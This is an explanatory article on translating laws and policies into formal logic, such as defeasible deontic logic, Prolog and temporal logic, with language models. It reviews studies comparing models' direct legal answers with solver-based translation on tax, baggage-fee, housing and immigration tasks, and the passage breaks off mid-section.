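# Translating Written Norms into Formal Logic with Language Models

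## What is being translated, and why use a formal language?

Norm formalization means rewriting laws, contracts and organisations' policies in a formal language, which has exact rules for what counts as a sentence and what each sentence means. A computer program can then work out what follows from a norm in a particular case. Lawyers and logicians have done this rewriting slowly, by hand, since the 1950s. In the last few years, researchers have begun to use large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do the translation. The intended uses range from checking a phone company's complaint files against a consumer code to stopping an AI system before it takes a step that its owner's policy forbids.

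### Norms, modalities and rules

A norm is a rule about what someone must, may or must not do. Logicians call the status that a norm gives an act its *deontic modality*, and they count three: obligatory, written [O]; permitted, [P]; and forbidden, [F]. To forbid an act is to oblige people to refrain from it, so the symbol [F] is only a convenience. With ¬ for "not" and *a* for any act:

[F] a = [O] ¬a

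Permission is less straightforward because it has two senses. In the textbook sense, an action is permitted if it is not prohibited ([P] a = ¬[O] ¬a), so any action the rules don't mention is permitted. Legal drafting often needs a stronger kind of permission, which a rule expressly grants and which overrides a prohibition. *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) limits permissions to this express kind. Its example is a traffic rule that prohibits U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign allows them.

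```
AtTrafficLight ⇒ [O] ¬UTurn
UTurnSign      ⇒ [P] UTurn
```

Each line is a rule, with a precondition before the arrow and a conclusion after it. `AtTrafficLight`, `UTurnSign` and `UTurn` are atoms, the smallest statements in the formalization, each true or false in a given case. The arrow marks a *defeasible* rule, which holds unless a stronger rule conflicts with it, so the line about the sign can serve as an exception to the ban. This language is defeasible deontic logic (DDL), which combines defeasible rules with the modalities.

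### What a solver does with the rules

A solver is a program that decides what follows from a set of formulas, or whether they can all be true together. Suppose someone gives a DDL solver the two traffic rules and one fact, that a driver is at a traffic light. The solver looks for a rule whose precondition the facts satisfy and finds the ban. It then looks for rules with the opposite conclusion and finds the permission. The permission requires a sign, which the facts don't include, so it does not apply and the ban stands. If the sign is added to the facts, the permission applies and blocks the ban.

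Cristani and colleagues state this procedure as exact proof conditions. An obligation holds if some applicable rule supports it and every rule for the opposite, including permissions, either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger obligation rule. The resulting proof is a finite list of steps, so a person who doubts the verdict can check it line by line.

Other solvers, known as SAT and SMT solvers, check whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. An auditor can enter the rules, a description of what a company did, and the assumption that nobody broke a rule. If these are inconsistent, the company has broken a rule. The same technique can check the rules without a particular case. The solver searches for a situation in which one clause requires what another forbids, and returns one if it exists.

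The computation doesn't use the English meaning of the label `UTurnSign`, so `p17` would work just as well. The label refers to roadside signs because whoever wrote the rule decided that it would, and whoever later enters the facts of a case uses it that way.

### A clause about closing complaints

Clause 8.2.1(a)(xiv) of the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, an industry code for phone and internet companies, is a real example of this pattern. It allows a supplier to close a complaint only if the consumer or former customer consents or the supplier has complied with clause 8.2.1(c), (d) or (e). *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) uses the clause as a running example.

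Clauses (c), (d) and (e) of the Code probably have similar requirements to a later standard based on it. In 2018 the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the regulator, adapted the Code's chapter on complaints into a binding standard, and ACMA's *Telecommunications (Consumer Complaints Handling) Industry Standard 2018* (2018) has a paragraph with the same structure. Its alternatives to consent are that the supplier has told a dissatisfied consumer about escalation and outside dispute resolution, has followed the procedure for dropping a frivolous or vexatious complaint, or has followed the procedure for a consumer it cannot reach.

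Split by hand, the complaint clause comes to one default prohibition and four permissions:

```
r0: complaint(X)                      ⇒ [F] closeComplaint(X)
r1: complaint(X), consentConsumer(X)  ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)
r2: complaint(X), complied8.2.1.c(X)  ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)
r3: complaint(X), complied8.2.1.d(X)  ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)
r4: complaint(X), complied8.2.1.e(X)  ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)
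```

X stands for any complaint, and a comma means "and". The "or" in the English text is written as separate rules, any one of which is enough. Each permission takes precedence over r0 where it applies.

Now suppose a supplier closes complaint 417 although the customer never agreed and the supplier did nothing under (c), (d) or (e). None of the permissions applies. The prohibition r0 does, nothing opposes it, and the solver reports that the supplier broke the rule. Delete r0 and run the case again: no rule applies to complaint 417 at all, and the solver derives nothing about closing it. If the surrounding software treats silence as permission, the closure passes. Worse, the four permissions no longer do any work, because a supplier needs no permission for an act that nothing forbids. The word "only" has dropped out of the translation, although each of the four remaining rules is true to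 the text. (Software could treat silence as prohibition instead. That would rescue this clause, and would also forbid suppliers everything else that the rules happen not to mention.)

The prohibition can also be written in a longer form that negates every exception in the precondition, so that closing is forbidden if there is no consent and the supplier has complied with none of the three clauses. A language model produced a rule of this form in one of Horner and colleagues' experiments, and they faulted it for needless atoms, since `complaint(X)` alone would have been enough. The two versions can also give different results. Under Cristani and colleagues' definitions, a negated atom in a DDL precondition is satisfied only if the solver can prove the negation. If the complaint file doesn't mention consent, the long prohibition never applies, while r0 still does.

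The short form is also easier to maintain, since a new ground for closing a complaint takes one new rule and leaves r0 unchanged. But someone still has to interpret each amendment. In April 2025 the Federal Register of Legislation's *Telecommunications (Consumer Complaints Handling) Industry Standard Amendment 2025 (No. 1)* (2025) added a case to the standard's definition of a "closed" complaint, under which a complaint about a network outage is closed if the supplier has implemented a "default resolution". The definition already referred to the paragraph on consent and its alternatives. Choosing whether to encode the new case as a further permission in the rule set or as a change to what `closeComplaint(X)` means requires a legal interpretation that the logic does not provide.

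### From symbolic drafting to language models

In *Symbolic Logic: A Razor-Edged Tool for Drafting and Interpreting Legal Documents* (1957), the American legal scholar Layman Allen proposed that lawyers break provisions into elementary statements and join them with connectives of fixed meaning. He mostly wanted to reduce ambiguity. In ordinary prose, it is often unclear whether an "unless" applies to a whole sentence or only to its last item, and symbolic drafting forces the writer to choose one reading.

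In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues translated a large part of the Act by hand into if-then rules that a computer could run to determine whether a person was a British citizen. Because citizenship is a status, the program could do much of this using definitions, without the formal treatment of obligation and permission that the complaint clause needs.

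Attempts to automate that step began around 2011, when researchers started to parse regulations with hand-written linguistic rules and derive the logical structure from the parse. Dragoni, Rizzi and colleagues (2016), in *Combining NLP Approaches for Rule Extraction from Legal Documents*, combined syntax-based extraction with a dictionary of word relations and a logical analysis of dependencies between pieces of text, and tested the combination on the same Australian Code. Horner and colleagues, one of whom worked on that project, report that the output was reasonable, but that it took many iterations to produce, the method was sensitive to the format of the input, and the time needed for a complete encoding hardly fell.

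Machine learning did not fix this at first. Ferraro, Lam and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Extraction of Legal Norms*, called relation extraction and semantic parsing promising. But Horner and colleagues later concluded from the same work that such methods needed very large training sets, which nobody had, and still did worse than hand-written rules. In December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022), in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, described the formalization of norms as one of the most traditional goals of legal informatics, but still listed the method of translation among its unsolved problems.

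Earlier learning methods needed a large corpus of laws paired with formulas. Because language models are already trained on vast amounts of ordinary text, they can work from far fewer examples. The best prompt in Horner and colleagues' study contained instructions and three worked examples.

### What coding by hand costs

The argument for automation is that manual encoding is slow. Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder can encode four to five pages a day, and that burnout is a serious concern. They call the figure anecdotal, though it comes from many large encoding projects.

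Cristani and colleagues tried to measure it. They trained 30 people in DDL, 23 of them jurists, and kept the 14 who coded accurately in a trial. Those 14 each translated seven passages from the Italian penal and private codes, between 673 and 2,344 characters long, and other participants tested the results on made-up cases with Houdini, a program that reasons in DDL. Coding took between 1.8 and 5.91 seconds per character, with a mean of 3.99. For a page of 1,800 characters that is about two hours on average, 54 minutes for the fastest coder and just under three hours for the slowest. (The paper prints a maximum of 3 hours 57 minutes, which does not fit its own figure per character.)

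Two hours a page is four pages in an eight-hour day, so the experiment matches the anecdote. I would not call them independent, since Governatori is an author of both papers. The experiment also left out the 16 people who did not code accurately, which, if anything, makes the measured pace look too fast. Legal expertise helped less than one might expect, with a correlation of only about −0.29 between self-rated expertise and time per character.

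Their projection for the whole Italian Criminal Code is more informative than the page rate. They estimate 2,813 hours in total: 485 to write the rules, at four seconds a character, 485 to find suitable test cases, 1,455 to code those cases and 388 to run the tests. Writing the rules is about 17% of the work, so a model that translated the Code instantly would still leave more than four-fifths of it, unless the model could also help with the testing.

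### One program translates, another decides

*Autoformalization* is formalization that a machine performs. Researchers in mathematics have used the word since 2018 for turning ordinary proofs into a form that software can verify. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) extends it to any formal language that supports reasoning. Under the paper's definition, the output must be a well-formed expression in the formal language and must be equivalent in meaning to the source text under some stated criterion. Because ordinary language is ambiguous and a formal language usually cannot express everything a sentence conveys, the criterion covers only the aspects of meaning that matter for the task. No program can apply this criterion directly, so people use a computable substitute, which Mensfelt and colleagues call a validation criterion. One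 example would be agreement with a lawyer's verdicts on a set of test cases.

Autoformalizing norms leads to a two-step design in which a language model translates the text into rules and a solver applies the rules to cases. Mensfelt and colleagues give two reasons for not letting the model do both. Models are good at translation but, as of September 2025, were still unreliable at complex inference, and their reasoning is difficult or impossible to verify formally. Better models weaken the first reason more than the second. A solver with the same rules and facts reaches the same verdict every time, and people can inspect its proof. Horner and colleagues, by contrast, got varying output from their models even with the settings fixed for reproducibility. The two-step design confines that variation to the translation, which people can review once and then reuse for thousands of cases.

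The solver's answer is only as good as the translation. Cristani and colleagues write that one can trust a rule-based system provided that one understands how it reasons and that its rules correctly represent the law. The solver meets the first condition but does not help with the second. Horner and colleagues' example of an incomplete formalization is the complaint clause with its four permissions and no prohibition. Those rules are valid DDL with the right modalities, yet a solver reasoning correctly from them would not flag the closing of complaint 417. To find the gap, someone has to compare the rules with the clause, or try a case like 417 knowing what the answer should be. The legal reading of a rule and the system's reading have to match. Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues, who formalized part of German traffic law for automated driving, call this the congruence problem in their contribution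 to Borges and colleagues' proceedings.

The facts of a case also need translating, and this can introduce legal judgements unnoticed. In one of Cristani and colleagues' test cases, a man named Mario poisons his abusive brother with arsenic. Italian law provides for life imprisonment where the killer used poison or acted with premeditation. Among the case "facts", the coders included a rule that buying the arsenic and poisoning his brother amounted to premeditation. A defence lawyer might well contest that rule, but the solver applied it as a premise.

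## Can language models reason about obligations without a solver?

An alternative to the two-step design is to give a language model the text of the rules and the facts of a case and ask for the verdict directly, which avoids translation errors. Researchers have compared the two approaches mostly on questions whose answers they can check exactly, such as how much tax a person owes.

The formal language in these comparisons is Prolog. A Prolog program is a set of facts and if-then rules, and a built-in solver tries to prove a query from them. Prolog has no symbols for obligation or permission, so a duty to pay tax becomes an amount, and a question about eligibility becomes a condition that the facts either meet or don't.

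### Tax cases

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) uses 100 invented cases from SARA, a dataset built in 2020 around nine sections of the US federal tax code. SARA's makers edited the sections to be self-contained and unambiguous, which removes a difficulty of real statutes. Each case describes a household and asks for the tax due, and an answer must be right to the dollar to count as correct. In the direct setting, the model reads the statutes and the case and works out the amount. In the second setting, it writes a Prolog program with the relevant rules and facts, and the solver computes the amount. If the program crashes or runs for more than ten seconds, the system gives no answer.

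In August 2025, whether answering directly or translating into Prolog worked better depended on the model. OpenAI's o3 got 56 of 100 cases right directly and 75 through Prolog. GPT-5 got 76 directly and 53 through Prolog, and DeepSeek-R1 got 74 directly and 38 through Prolog. All 24 of GPT-5's direct failures were wrong amounts, while 13 of its 47 Prolog failures were wrong amounts and the other 34 were programs that gave no usable result. A wrong amount can do more harm than no result, because a taxpayer may file it instead of going to an accountant.

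Jurayj and colleagues put a price on the difference by averaging a cost over the 100 cases:

```
answer too high                                → the amount overstated
answer too low by more than $5,000 or 10%
  of the true tax, whichever is larger         → 20% of the shortfall
no answer                                      → $270
anything else                                  → $0
```

The 20% is a statutory penalty, and the $270 is what an average American spends on filing. On this measure, o3's direct answers cost $6,432 a case and its Prolog answers cost $47. For GPT-5 the figures are $299 and $123, but the $299 has a margin of ±$288 because most of it comes from a few large errors. The formula also assigns no cost to small underpayments.

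A system can decline to answer without a solver, too. Jurayj and colleagues ran each method twice and accepted an answer only when the two runs agreed. GPT-5, answering directly twice, got 73 right and 9 wrong and left 18 open, which is better than its single Prolog attempt on both right and wrong answers. (The estimated cost was still higher, at $219, again with a very wide margin.)

The solver helped most when people had already written the rules. In a third setting, the solver loaded a hand-made Prolog version of the nine sections, and the model only had to encode the facts, with the five most similar solved cases as examples. GPT-4.1 went from 39 right to 87, GPT-5 from 53 to 86, and DeepSeek-V3 from 11 to 78. GPT-5's cost fell to $15.78 a case, not counting the work of translating the statutes by hand. (In the paper's discussion, that figure is for a version requiring two matching answers,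 but the results list it for a single attempt and give $29.28 for the pair.) Models trained for long reasoning lost their advantage in this setting. DeepSeek-R1 got 40 right, about half as many as V3, the model it was built from. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that long chains of reasoning interfere with a task that is mostly imitating examples.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, ran a similar test in May 2026 on twelve models, the newest from late 2025. They too used the hand-written statute rules, and they added SARA's yes/no questions. All twelve models did better through Prolog on questions asking for an amount, but better answering directly on yes/no questions.

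The gap varied widely between models. GPT-4o's accuracy on amounts rose from 10% when it calculated them directly to 82% when it used Prolog. GPT-5.1's rose only from 82.3% to 83.3%, a difference of about one case, while GPT-5.2's still rose by 15 points. Direct calculation has improved much faster between model generations than the encoding of facts, which was already above 80% with GPT-4o. The solver's lead may therefore keep shrinking on problems of this size.

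Using Prolog lowered accuracy more on yes/no questions with nothing to calculate, such as whether someone counts as a dependent, than on those involving figures. GPT-5's score fell from 90% when answering directly to 81% through Prolog on the first kind, and from 98% to 95% on the second. A likely reason is that hand-written rules match each fact in only one form, while Jurayj and colleagues point out that several encodings of the same fact may be reasonable.

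SARA is public, so models may have seen the answers in training. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested for this with a multiple-choice quiz that asked models to pick out the original wording of a case from close paraphrases. After correction for guessing and for preferred answer positions, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o about 25%. They then changed the numbers in the statutes and cases and recomputed the answers. On yes/no questions involving numbers, GPT-5's score when answering directly fell from 98% to 85% with new rules, and to 73% with new rules and new cases. When it used Prolog, its score stayed at 95%. The direct-answer score of GPT-4.1, which had done poorly on the quiz, did not fall.

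That pattern fits memorization, although Kordjamshidi and colleagues accept that the quiz results alone show only a correlation. The false claims in the altered cases missed the correct tax by only 1 to 5%, so some of the drop may come from harder arithmetic. When the question asked for the amount itself, GPT-5's direct score fell only from 80% to 74%. The experiment does show that changing the numbers in a rule barely affects a system that looks them up in a program, which matters for law that legislators amend every year.

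### DeonticBench: four areas of law and policy

In both tax studies the solver did best with rules that people had written. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DEONTICBENCH*, removed that help. In their benchmark, published in April 2026, the model has to produce the rules as well as the facts for every case. It has 6,232 tasks:

- 100 tax amounts and 276 yes/no tax questions from SARA
- 300 airline baggage fees from RuleArena, a 2025 benchmark of 816 tasks in which models apply real-world rules
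- 5,314 yes/no questions about US state housing law
- 242 US immigration appeals, which the model must accept or dismiss

The label "deontic" fits some of these tasks only loosely. Housing makes up 85% of them, and its sample question, whether municipal courts are the first to hear eviction cases in Michigan, is about jurisdiction rather than obligation.

In one baggage problem, Linda flies business class on a $186 ticket and checks four bags. Two are free, the third costs $150 and the fourth $200, and any bag can incur a surcharge for size or weight. The choice of free bags affects the total because a free bag has a higher weight limit. If the 54-pound bag is one of them, its surcharge drops from $100 to $30, and the total is $1,166. The reference program tries every pair and keeps the cheapest. A model answering directly has to find that pair by reasoning in prose.

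Dou and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models, all from 2025, in three settings: a direct answer, a Prolog program written without examples, and a Prolog program written after seeing worked examples. They scored them on small "hard" subsets. For tax amounts and baggage fees the score is the percentage of answers within a dollar of the right one. For yes/no tasks it is macro-F1, which averages performance on the two possible answers so that a model can't score well by always saying yes:

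```
F1(yes)  = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)
F1(no)   = 2·TN / (2·TN + FP + FN)
macro-F1 = (F1(yes) + F1(no)) / 2
```

TP and TN are the correct yes and no answers, FP and FN the wrong ones. Multiplied by 100, as here, tossing a coin scores about 50 on a balanced set. A program that fails to run counts as a wrong answer. These are the results for three of the stronger models, with the number of hard cases in brackets:

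| Model | Setting | Tax amount (35) | Baggage fee (80) | Tax yes/no (30) | Immigration (28) | Housing (78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Direct | 33.5 | 37.8 | 59.5 | 52.6 | 20.8 |
| | Prolog, no examples | 44.4 | 18.5 | 32.3 | 48.5 | 39.6 |
| | Prolog, examples | 15.2 | 90.8 | 29.5 | 49.4 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Direct | 15.9 | 28.4 | 54.0 | 71.5 | 18.4 |
| | Prolog, no examples | 44.0 | 40.2 | 20.2 | 65.9 | 41.2 |
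| | Prolog, examples | 33.1 | 52.3 | 28.7 | 61.4 | 46.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Direct | 41.2 | 6.2 | 70.0 | 7.2 | 32.1 |
| | Prolog, no examples | 21.9 | 5.7 | 43.9 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| | Prolog, examples | 21.6 | 85.8 | 28.7 | 63.1 | 42.9 |

Neither answering directly nor translating into Prolog is better on every task. Prolog with examples does far better on baggage fees, while direct answers do better on yes/no tax questions. Many of the other differences are too small to be conclusive given the number of cases. On yes/no tax questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 70.0 when answering directly (95% interval 53 to 86) and 43.9 through Prolog without examples (27 to 61), so the intervals overlap. On baggage fees, o3's intervals are far apart, at 84 to 96 through Prolog with examples and 26 to 49 when answering directly.

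The solver accounts for only part of that large gap. The airline's policy is the same in every case, so a worked example gives the model much of the fee schedule already written in Prolog, while the direct setting has no examples. Without examples, o3 scored 18.5 through Prolog, half its direct score. As with the tax result, the solver route seems to do well when someone has already encoded the rules. But examples don't always help. On tax amounts, where the statutes are also the same in every case, they cut o3's score from 44.4 to 15.2.

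The selection of hard cases further complicates the comparison. Dou and colleagues had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Prolog twice for every task, and shortlisted the tasks where at least one attempt failed. People then removed the noisy or ambiguous ones. Tasks chosen for failures in Prolog are bound to make Prolog look worse against direct answers than a random sample would. The selection may also partly explain why GPT-5.1 beat GPT-5.2 in most areas, a result Dou and colleagues found notable, since the shortlist was based partly on GPT-5.2's failures but not on GPT-5.1's.

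Selecting for failure also picks up any cases where the answer key is wrong or debatable. The key to the Michigan question is "yes", but one of the two provisions supplied with it makes the municipal court the proper venue in districts where no district court operates, so a careful lawyer might well answer "no". On housing, every model's direct score is far below what random guessing would give on a balanced set, which raises doubts about the questions as well as the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably scored 7.2 on immigration because the scoring treats an answer that the software can't parse as the opposite of the right one.

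These scores are useful for comparing settings and seeing how models fail, but none of them estimates how often a model would err on ordinary cases.

### Wrong answers and programs that don't run

Most failures across the benchmark were wrong answers, whether the model wrote Prolog or answered directly. Writing Prolog more often gave no result, and answering directly more often gave a wrong one, as in the tax study. Dou and colleagues suggest using this pattern by having a cheap model handle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a stronger one. That would need a reliable signal of confidence, which they leave to future work. A program's failure to run is such a signal, but it doesn't catch programs that run and return a wrong answer.

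To find out why programs went wrong, researchers took the hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt and compared the models' Prolog with reference programs.

| Area | Examples given? | Wrong rule | Wrong fact | Wrong calculation | Programming bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amount | Yes | 31% | 42% | 22% | 6% |
| | No | 35% | 52% | 13% | – |
| Tax yes/no | Yes | 55% | 45% | – | – |
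| | No | 47% | 42% | 12% | – |
| Baggage fee | Yes | – | – | 100% | – |
| | No | 12% | 6% | 75% | 7% |
| Housing | Yes | 96.8% | – | – | 3.2% |
| | No | 93.5% | – | – | 6.5% |
| Immigration | Yes | 42.6% | 11.5% | – | 42.3% |
| | No | 77.3% | – | – | 22.7% |

"Wrong rule" means that the model applied the wrong statute, subsection or fee schedule. "Wrong fact" means that it had the right rule but encoded, say, the wrong filing status. A wrong calculation is an error in a threshold or in an optimization like the choice of free bags. (The immigration row with examples adds up to 96.4%.)

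In the housing and immigration cases, then, the solver mostly ran correctly but on the wrong law. Neither better programming nor a better solver would fix that. The baggage errors are nearly all calculation errors, even though the solver does the calculating, because the model still has to write down the thresholds and the method for choosing the free bags, and the solver follows whatever the model wrote. The 100% also rests on very few cases. o3 scored 90.8, so all three models can have failed every time on at most about seven of the 80 cases. The table covers only whole cases that went wrong, so it does not show how often a model garbles the wording of a single norm.

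The reference programs are not strictly a gold standard either. o3 wrote them, and experts checked a sample. Dou and colleagues kept a program if it ran cleanly and gave the right answer, but a program can do both by building the outcome into its rules. In one immigration case, a party posted a bond for a foreign national and failed to produce that person when the authorities asked in writing. The party argues that a defective notice to appear in removal proceedings excuses the failure. The reference program has a rule that the defect is no defence, which is the point in dispute, so it gives the right answer for this case but would be little use for deciding another.

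Training a model specifically for this work has brought limited gains. Dou and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, to imitate the reference programs, then to prefer them to its own earlier output. Finally, they used reinforcement learning. The model wrote five programs for each problem, and the solver ran them. A program scored 1 point for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program that failed to run scored up to 0.2, in proportion to how many of its predicates (relation names with their number of arguments) matched the reference.

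With examples in the prompt, the fully trained model scored 60.4 on baggage fees, up from 15.9, and 46.4 on immigration, up from 10.3. Scores on tax amounts stayed below 10 regardless of training. Without examples, the baggage-fee score stayed near zero, so training on programs for the airline's policy did not enable the model to write one from the policy's text alone. When Dou and colleagues raised the reasoning effort at answer time on tax amounts, scores sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

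### What models make of "must" and "may"

Reaching a final verdict on a tax bill requires many skills. Three other studies address obligation more directly by examining whether models draw the right inferences from it, whether they recognize it, and how often they express it.

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether five models could tell if a conclusion followed. The test had 640 short problems about what people must or may do, 480 parallel problems about what is certain or possible, and 960 syllogisms split evenly between the two subjects. The best model, GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 84% on the obligation problems and 94% on the certainty problems without examples, and 97% and 92% with examples. On the syllogisms, it did better with obligations than with certainty in both settings, so obligation is not harder in general.

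One weakness was odd. From "a is obligatory" it follows, in standard deontic logic, that a is permitted. It also follows that if a is not permitted, it is not obligatory. These are the same inference, forwards and backwards:

```
[O] a,  therefore  [P] a
¬[P] a, therefore  ¬[O] a
```

Without examples, GPT-4o accepted the second every time and the first only 57% of the time. Ozeki and colleagues attribute many of the failures to how the problems express permission. Given the premise that you must look after your health, GPT-4o did not conclude that you "can choose to" do so, because it took that phrase to mean that doing so was optional.

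GPT-4o's answer is defensible. In ordinary English, "you can choose to" usually means that you may do it and may also leave it, or [P] a and [P] ¬a, and the second permission contradicts the obligation. The benchmark counts the answer as a reasoning error, but it is at least as much a disagreement about what the sentence means. That makes it more relevant to translation, because a solver will apply both inferences consistently once it has the formula, but someone still has to decide whether "can choose to" in a policy means one permission or two.

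The benchmark also departs from standard logic on Ross's paradox. Standard logic lets one infer "you must post the letter or burn it" from "you must post the letter". Ozeki and colleagues follow common sense and mark this inference as invalid. GPT-4o agreed only 40% of the time when given no examples, but always agreed when given some. A formal language conveniently determines in advance whether such inferences are valid, but lawyers may reject the result.

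Content also affected accuracy. On the obligation problems, GPT-4o scored 94% when the sentences fitted common sense and 72% when they contradicted it, for instance by stating that nobody is obliged to care for their children. Real rules are sometimes strange, and a model that relies on plausibility will tend to get those wrong. A solver can't be misled this way because it doesn't use the meaning of the labels. Strange content could still mislead the model that writes the formula, although Ozeki and colleagues did not test translation.

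A model has to recognize an obligation before it can formalize it. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) studied which cues models use to do this. In June 2025, they added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to 445 sentences from a set about duties and 445 from a set about everyday situations, and asked six or more models whether each sentence was "deontic". GPT-4o classified 2% of the everyday sentences as deontic without such a word and 98% with one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share rose from 1% to 86%. "Must" had the strongest effect and "have to" the weakest.

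A sentence with "must" is deontic in the linguist's sense whatever it is about, so the question is a little unfair. But the effect persisted when Park and colleagues asked whether the sentence was an obligation, or whether it demanded compliance in all cases. People showed a smaller effect. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the everyday sentences at 1.90 without the word and 3.33 with it, while GPT-4o's ratings rose from 0.10 to 4.90. Park and colleagues report that combining examples with explicit reasoning reduces the bias.

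The opposite error may matter more for laws and policies. When sentences about duties lacked the keyword, GPT-4o found an obligation in only 6% of them and rated them 0.30 out of 5, while people rated them 3.11. Drafters often impose duties without any such word, as in "the supplier is responsible for the cost of repairs". A translator that relies on keywords would miss those duties and turn some harmless uses of "should" into obligations. Park and colleagues used everyday sentences, so we don't know how large either error would be on legal text.

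*The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026), an August 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, counts how often models use words of obligation themselves. It compares millions of words of human and machine text, including stories based on news articles and answers to questions, and checks the result on student essays and on personal advice from eleven models. Machine text contained fewer words of obligation overall. The shortfall was mainly in "should", "have to" and "had to", while models used "need to" at least as often as people in instructions and answers. The paper is inconsistent about "must", which the abstract lists among the underused words and the introduction lists among those that models use at least as often as people.

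Word counts in stories and advice are weak evidence of how a model reads a statute. They could matter when a model restates a formal rule in plain English for a person to check. If the model softened "must" to "need to consider", the reviewer would be approving a weaker rule than the one the solver applies. Hart and colleagues did not study that use.

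## Which formal language suits which rule?

The comparisons between solvers and direct answers all used Prolog, which was enough for tax bills and baggage fees. The complaint clause needs more because it contains a ban, four exceptions, an order of events (consent before closing) and the possibility of a breach. Formal languages differ in how many of these they can express.

Two cases show the differences. In complaint 417, from the earlier example, the supplier closed the complaint without consent and without following (c), (d) or (e). In complaint 418, a new case, the supplier closed the complaint on Monday and the customer agreed on Thursday.

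### Exceptions and breaches in DDL

```
r0: complaint(X)                      ⇒ [O] ¬closeComplaint(X)
r1: complaint(X), consentConsumer(X)  ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)
r1 > r0
```

The last line is part of the *superiority relation*, which determines which rule prevails when two conflicting rules both apply. Rules r2 to r4, for clauses (c), (d) and (e), look like r1 and also outrank r0.

As with the U-turn rules, the solver has to deal with every rule for the opposite conclusion. In Horner and colleagues' terms, it either discards the rule, because the precondition fails, or defeats it with a stronger one. Suppose the customer has consented, and the solver tries to derive the ban:

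1. r0 supports the ban and applies, because there is a complaint.
2. The counterarguments are r1 to r4, which permit closing.
3. The solver discards r2, r3 and r4, because the facts don't satisfy their preconditions.
4. r1 applies, and no stronger rule supports the ban, so the attempt fails.

The solver then tries to derive the permission. Rule r1 applies, and the only counterargument is r0. The solver can't discard r0, because it applies too, but r1 defeats it because r1 > r0, so closing is permitted.

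If the translator omits the line `r1 > r0`, the solver derives neither the ban nor the permission. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) calls an express permission strong and the mere absence of a ban a weak permission. Without the line, the supplier has only a weak permission. The supplier may still close the complaint, but any other rule with `[P] closeComplaint(X)` in its precondition no longer applies.

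In complaint 417 the ban stands alongside the fact that the supplier closed the complaint. DDL treats this pair as a violation and not as a contradiction, so further rules can build on it. Governatori and colleagues write chains of duties with the symbol ⊗:

```
Invoice ⇒ [O] PayBy7days ⊗ Pay5%Interest ⊗ Pay10%Interest
```

Each duty comes into force when the customer breaches the one before it. A customer who breaches the first two and then pays with 10% interest counts as compliant, though to a lower degree. In another of their examples, a civil penalty of 2,000 units makes up for running a credit business without a licence. That reading suits this example less well than late payment, because few regulators would call someone compliant for having paid the penalty.

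This encoding has no place for time. The atom `consentConsumer(418)` carries no date, so Thursday's consent makes Monday's closing lawful.

### Order of events in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes *runs*. A run is an endless sequence of states, and in each state every atom is either true or false. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, defines the operators along these lines:

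```
X p     p holds in the next state
F p     p holds now or in some later state
G p     p holds now and in every later state
p U q   q holds at some point, and p holds at every point before it
p W q   (p U q) ∨ G p
```

W is "weak until". The complaint clause becomes

```
¬close W (consent ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e)
```

The formula says that the supplier must not close the complaint until one of the four grounds holds. "Weak" means that the grounds may never arise, in which case the supplier must never close the complaint. If U replaced W, a supplier that left a complaint open forever because no ground arose would be non-compliant. Unlike the DDL rules, the formula catches complaint 418, because the supplier closed it before any of the grounds held.

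The formula also has a gap, because it requires nothing more once any ground has held. A customer who consents on Monday and withdraws consent on Tuesday has lost the protection. The alternative `G(close → (consent ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e))` requires a ground to hold at closing, if `consent` means consent still in force. This version better fits the Code, which allows closing "with the consent of the Consumer".

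Governatori, who also helped to develop DDL, has a deeper objection. To check compliance in LTL is to ask whether the rules and the behaviour can be true together, and a breach makes them inconsistent. But people break real norms all the time, and the norms stay in force. Suppose the Code also said that a supplier who closes a complaint illegally must reopen it. The obvious formula is

```
(G ¬close ∧ close) → F reopen
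```

The part in brackets is a contradiction, since `G ¬close` already rules out closing now. The condition never holds, so the formula never requires anyone to reopen a complaint. An LTL formula separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones. After the supplier has closed complaint 417, the run is unacceptable, but the formula does not express that the supplier was, and perhaps still is, under a duty.

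Governatori illustrates the problem with an invented Privacy Act. The Act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but excuses a violator who destroys the data before accessing them. It also forbids collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information. A company with no court order collects both kinds and destroys the personal data. This excuses the collection of personal data but does not make it permitted, so collecting the medical information is illegal. Under Governatori's LTL version of the Act, however, the company counts as compliant.

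Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, blamed the translation. Governatori had written "permitted" as F, "will happen eventually", which means something else. They gave three ordinary LTL formulas that sort runs into compliant, weakly compliant (with an excused breach) and violating. The formula for violating runs is

```
F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))
```

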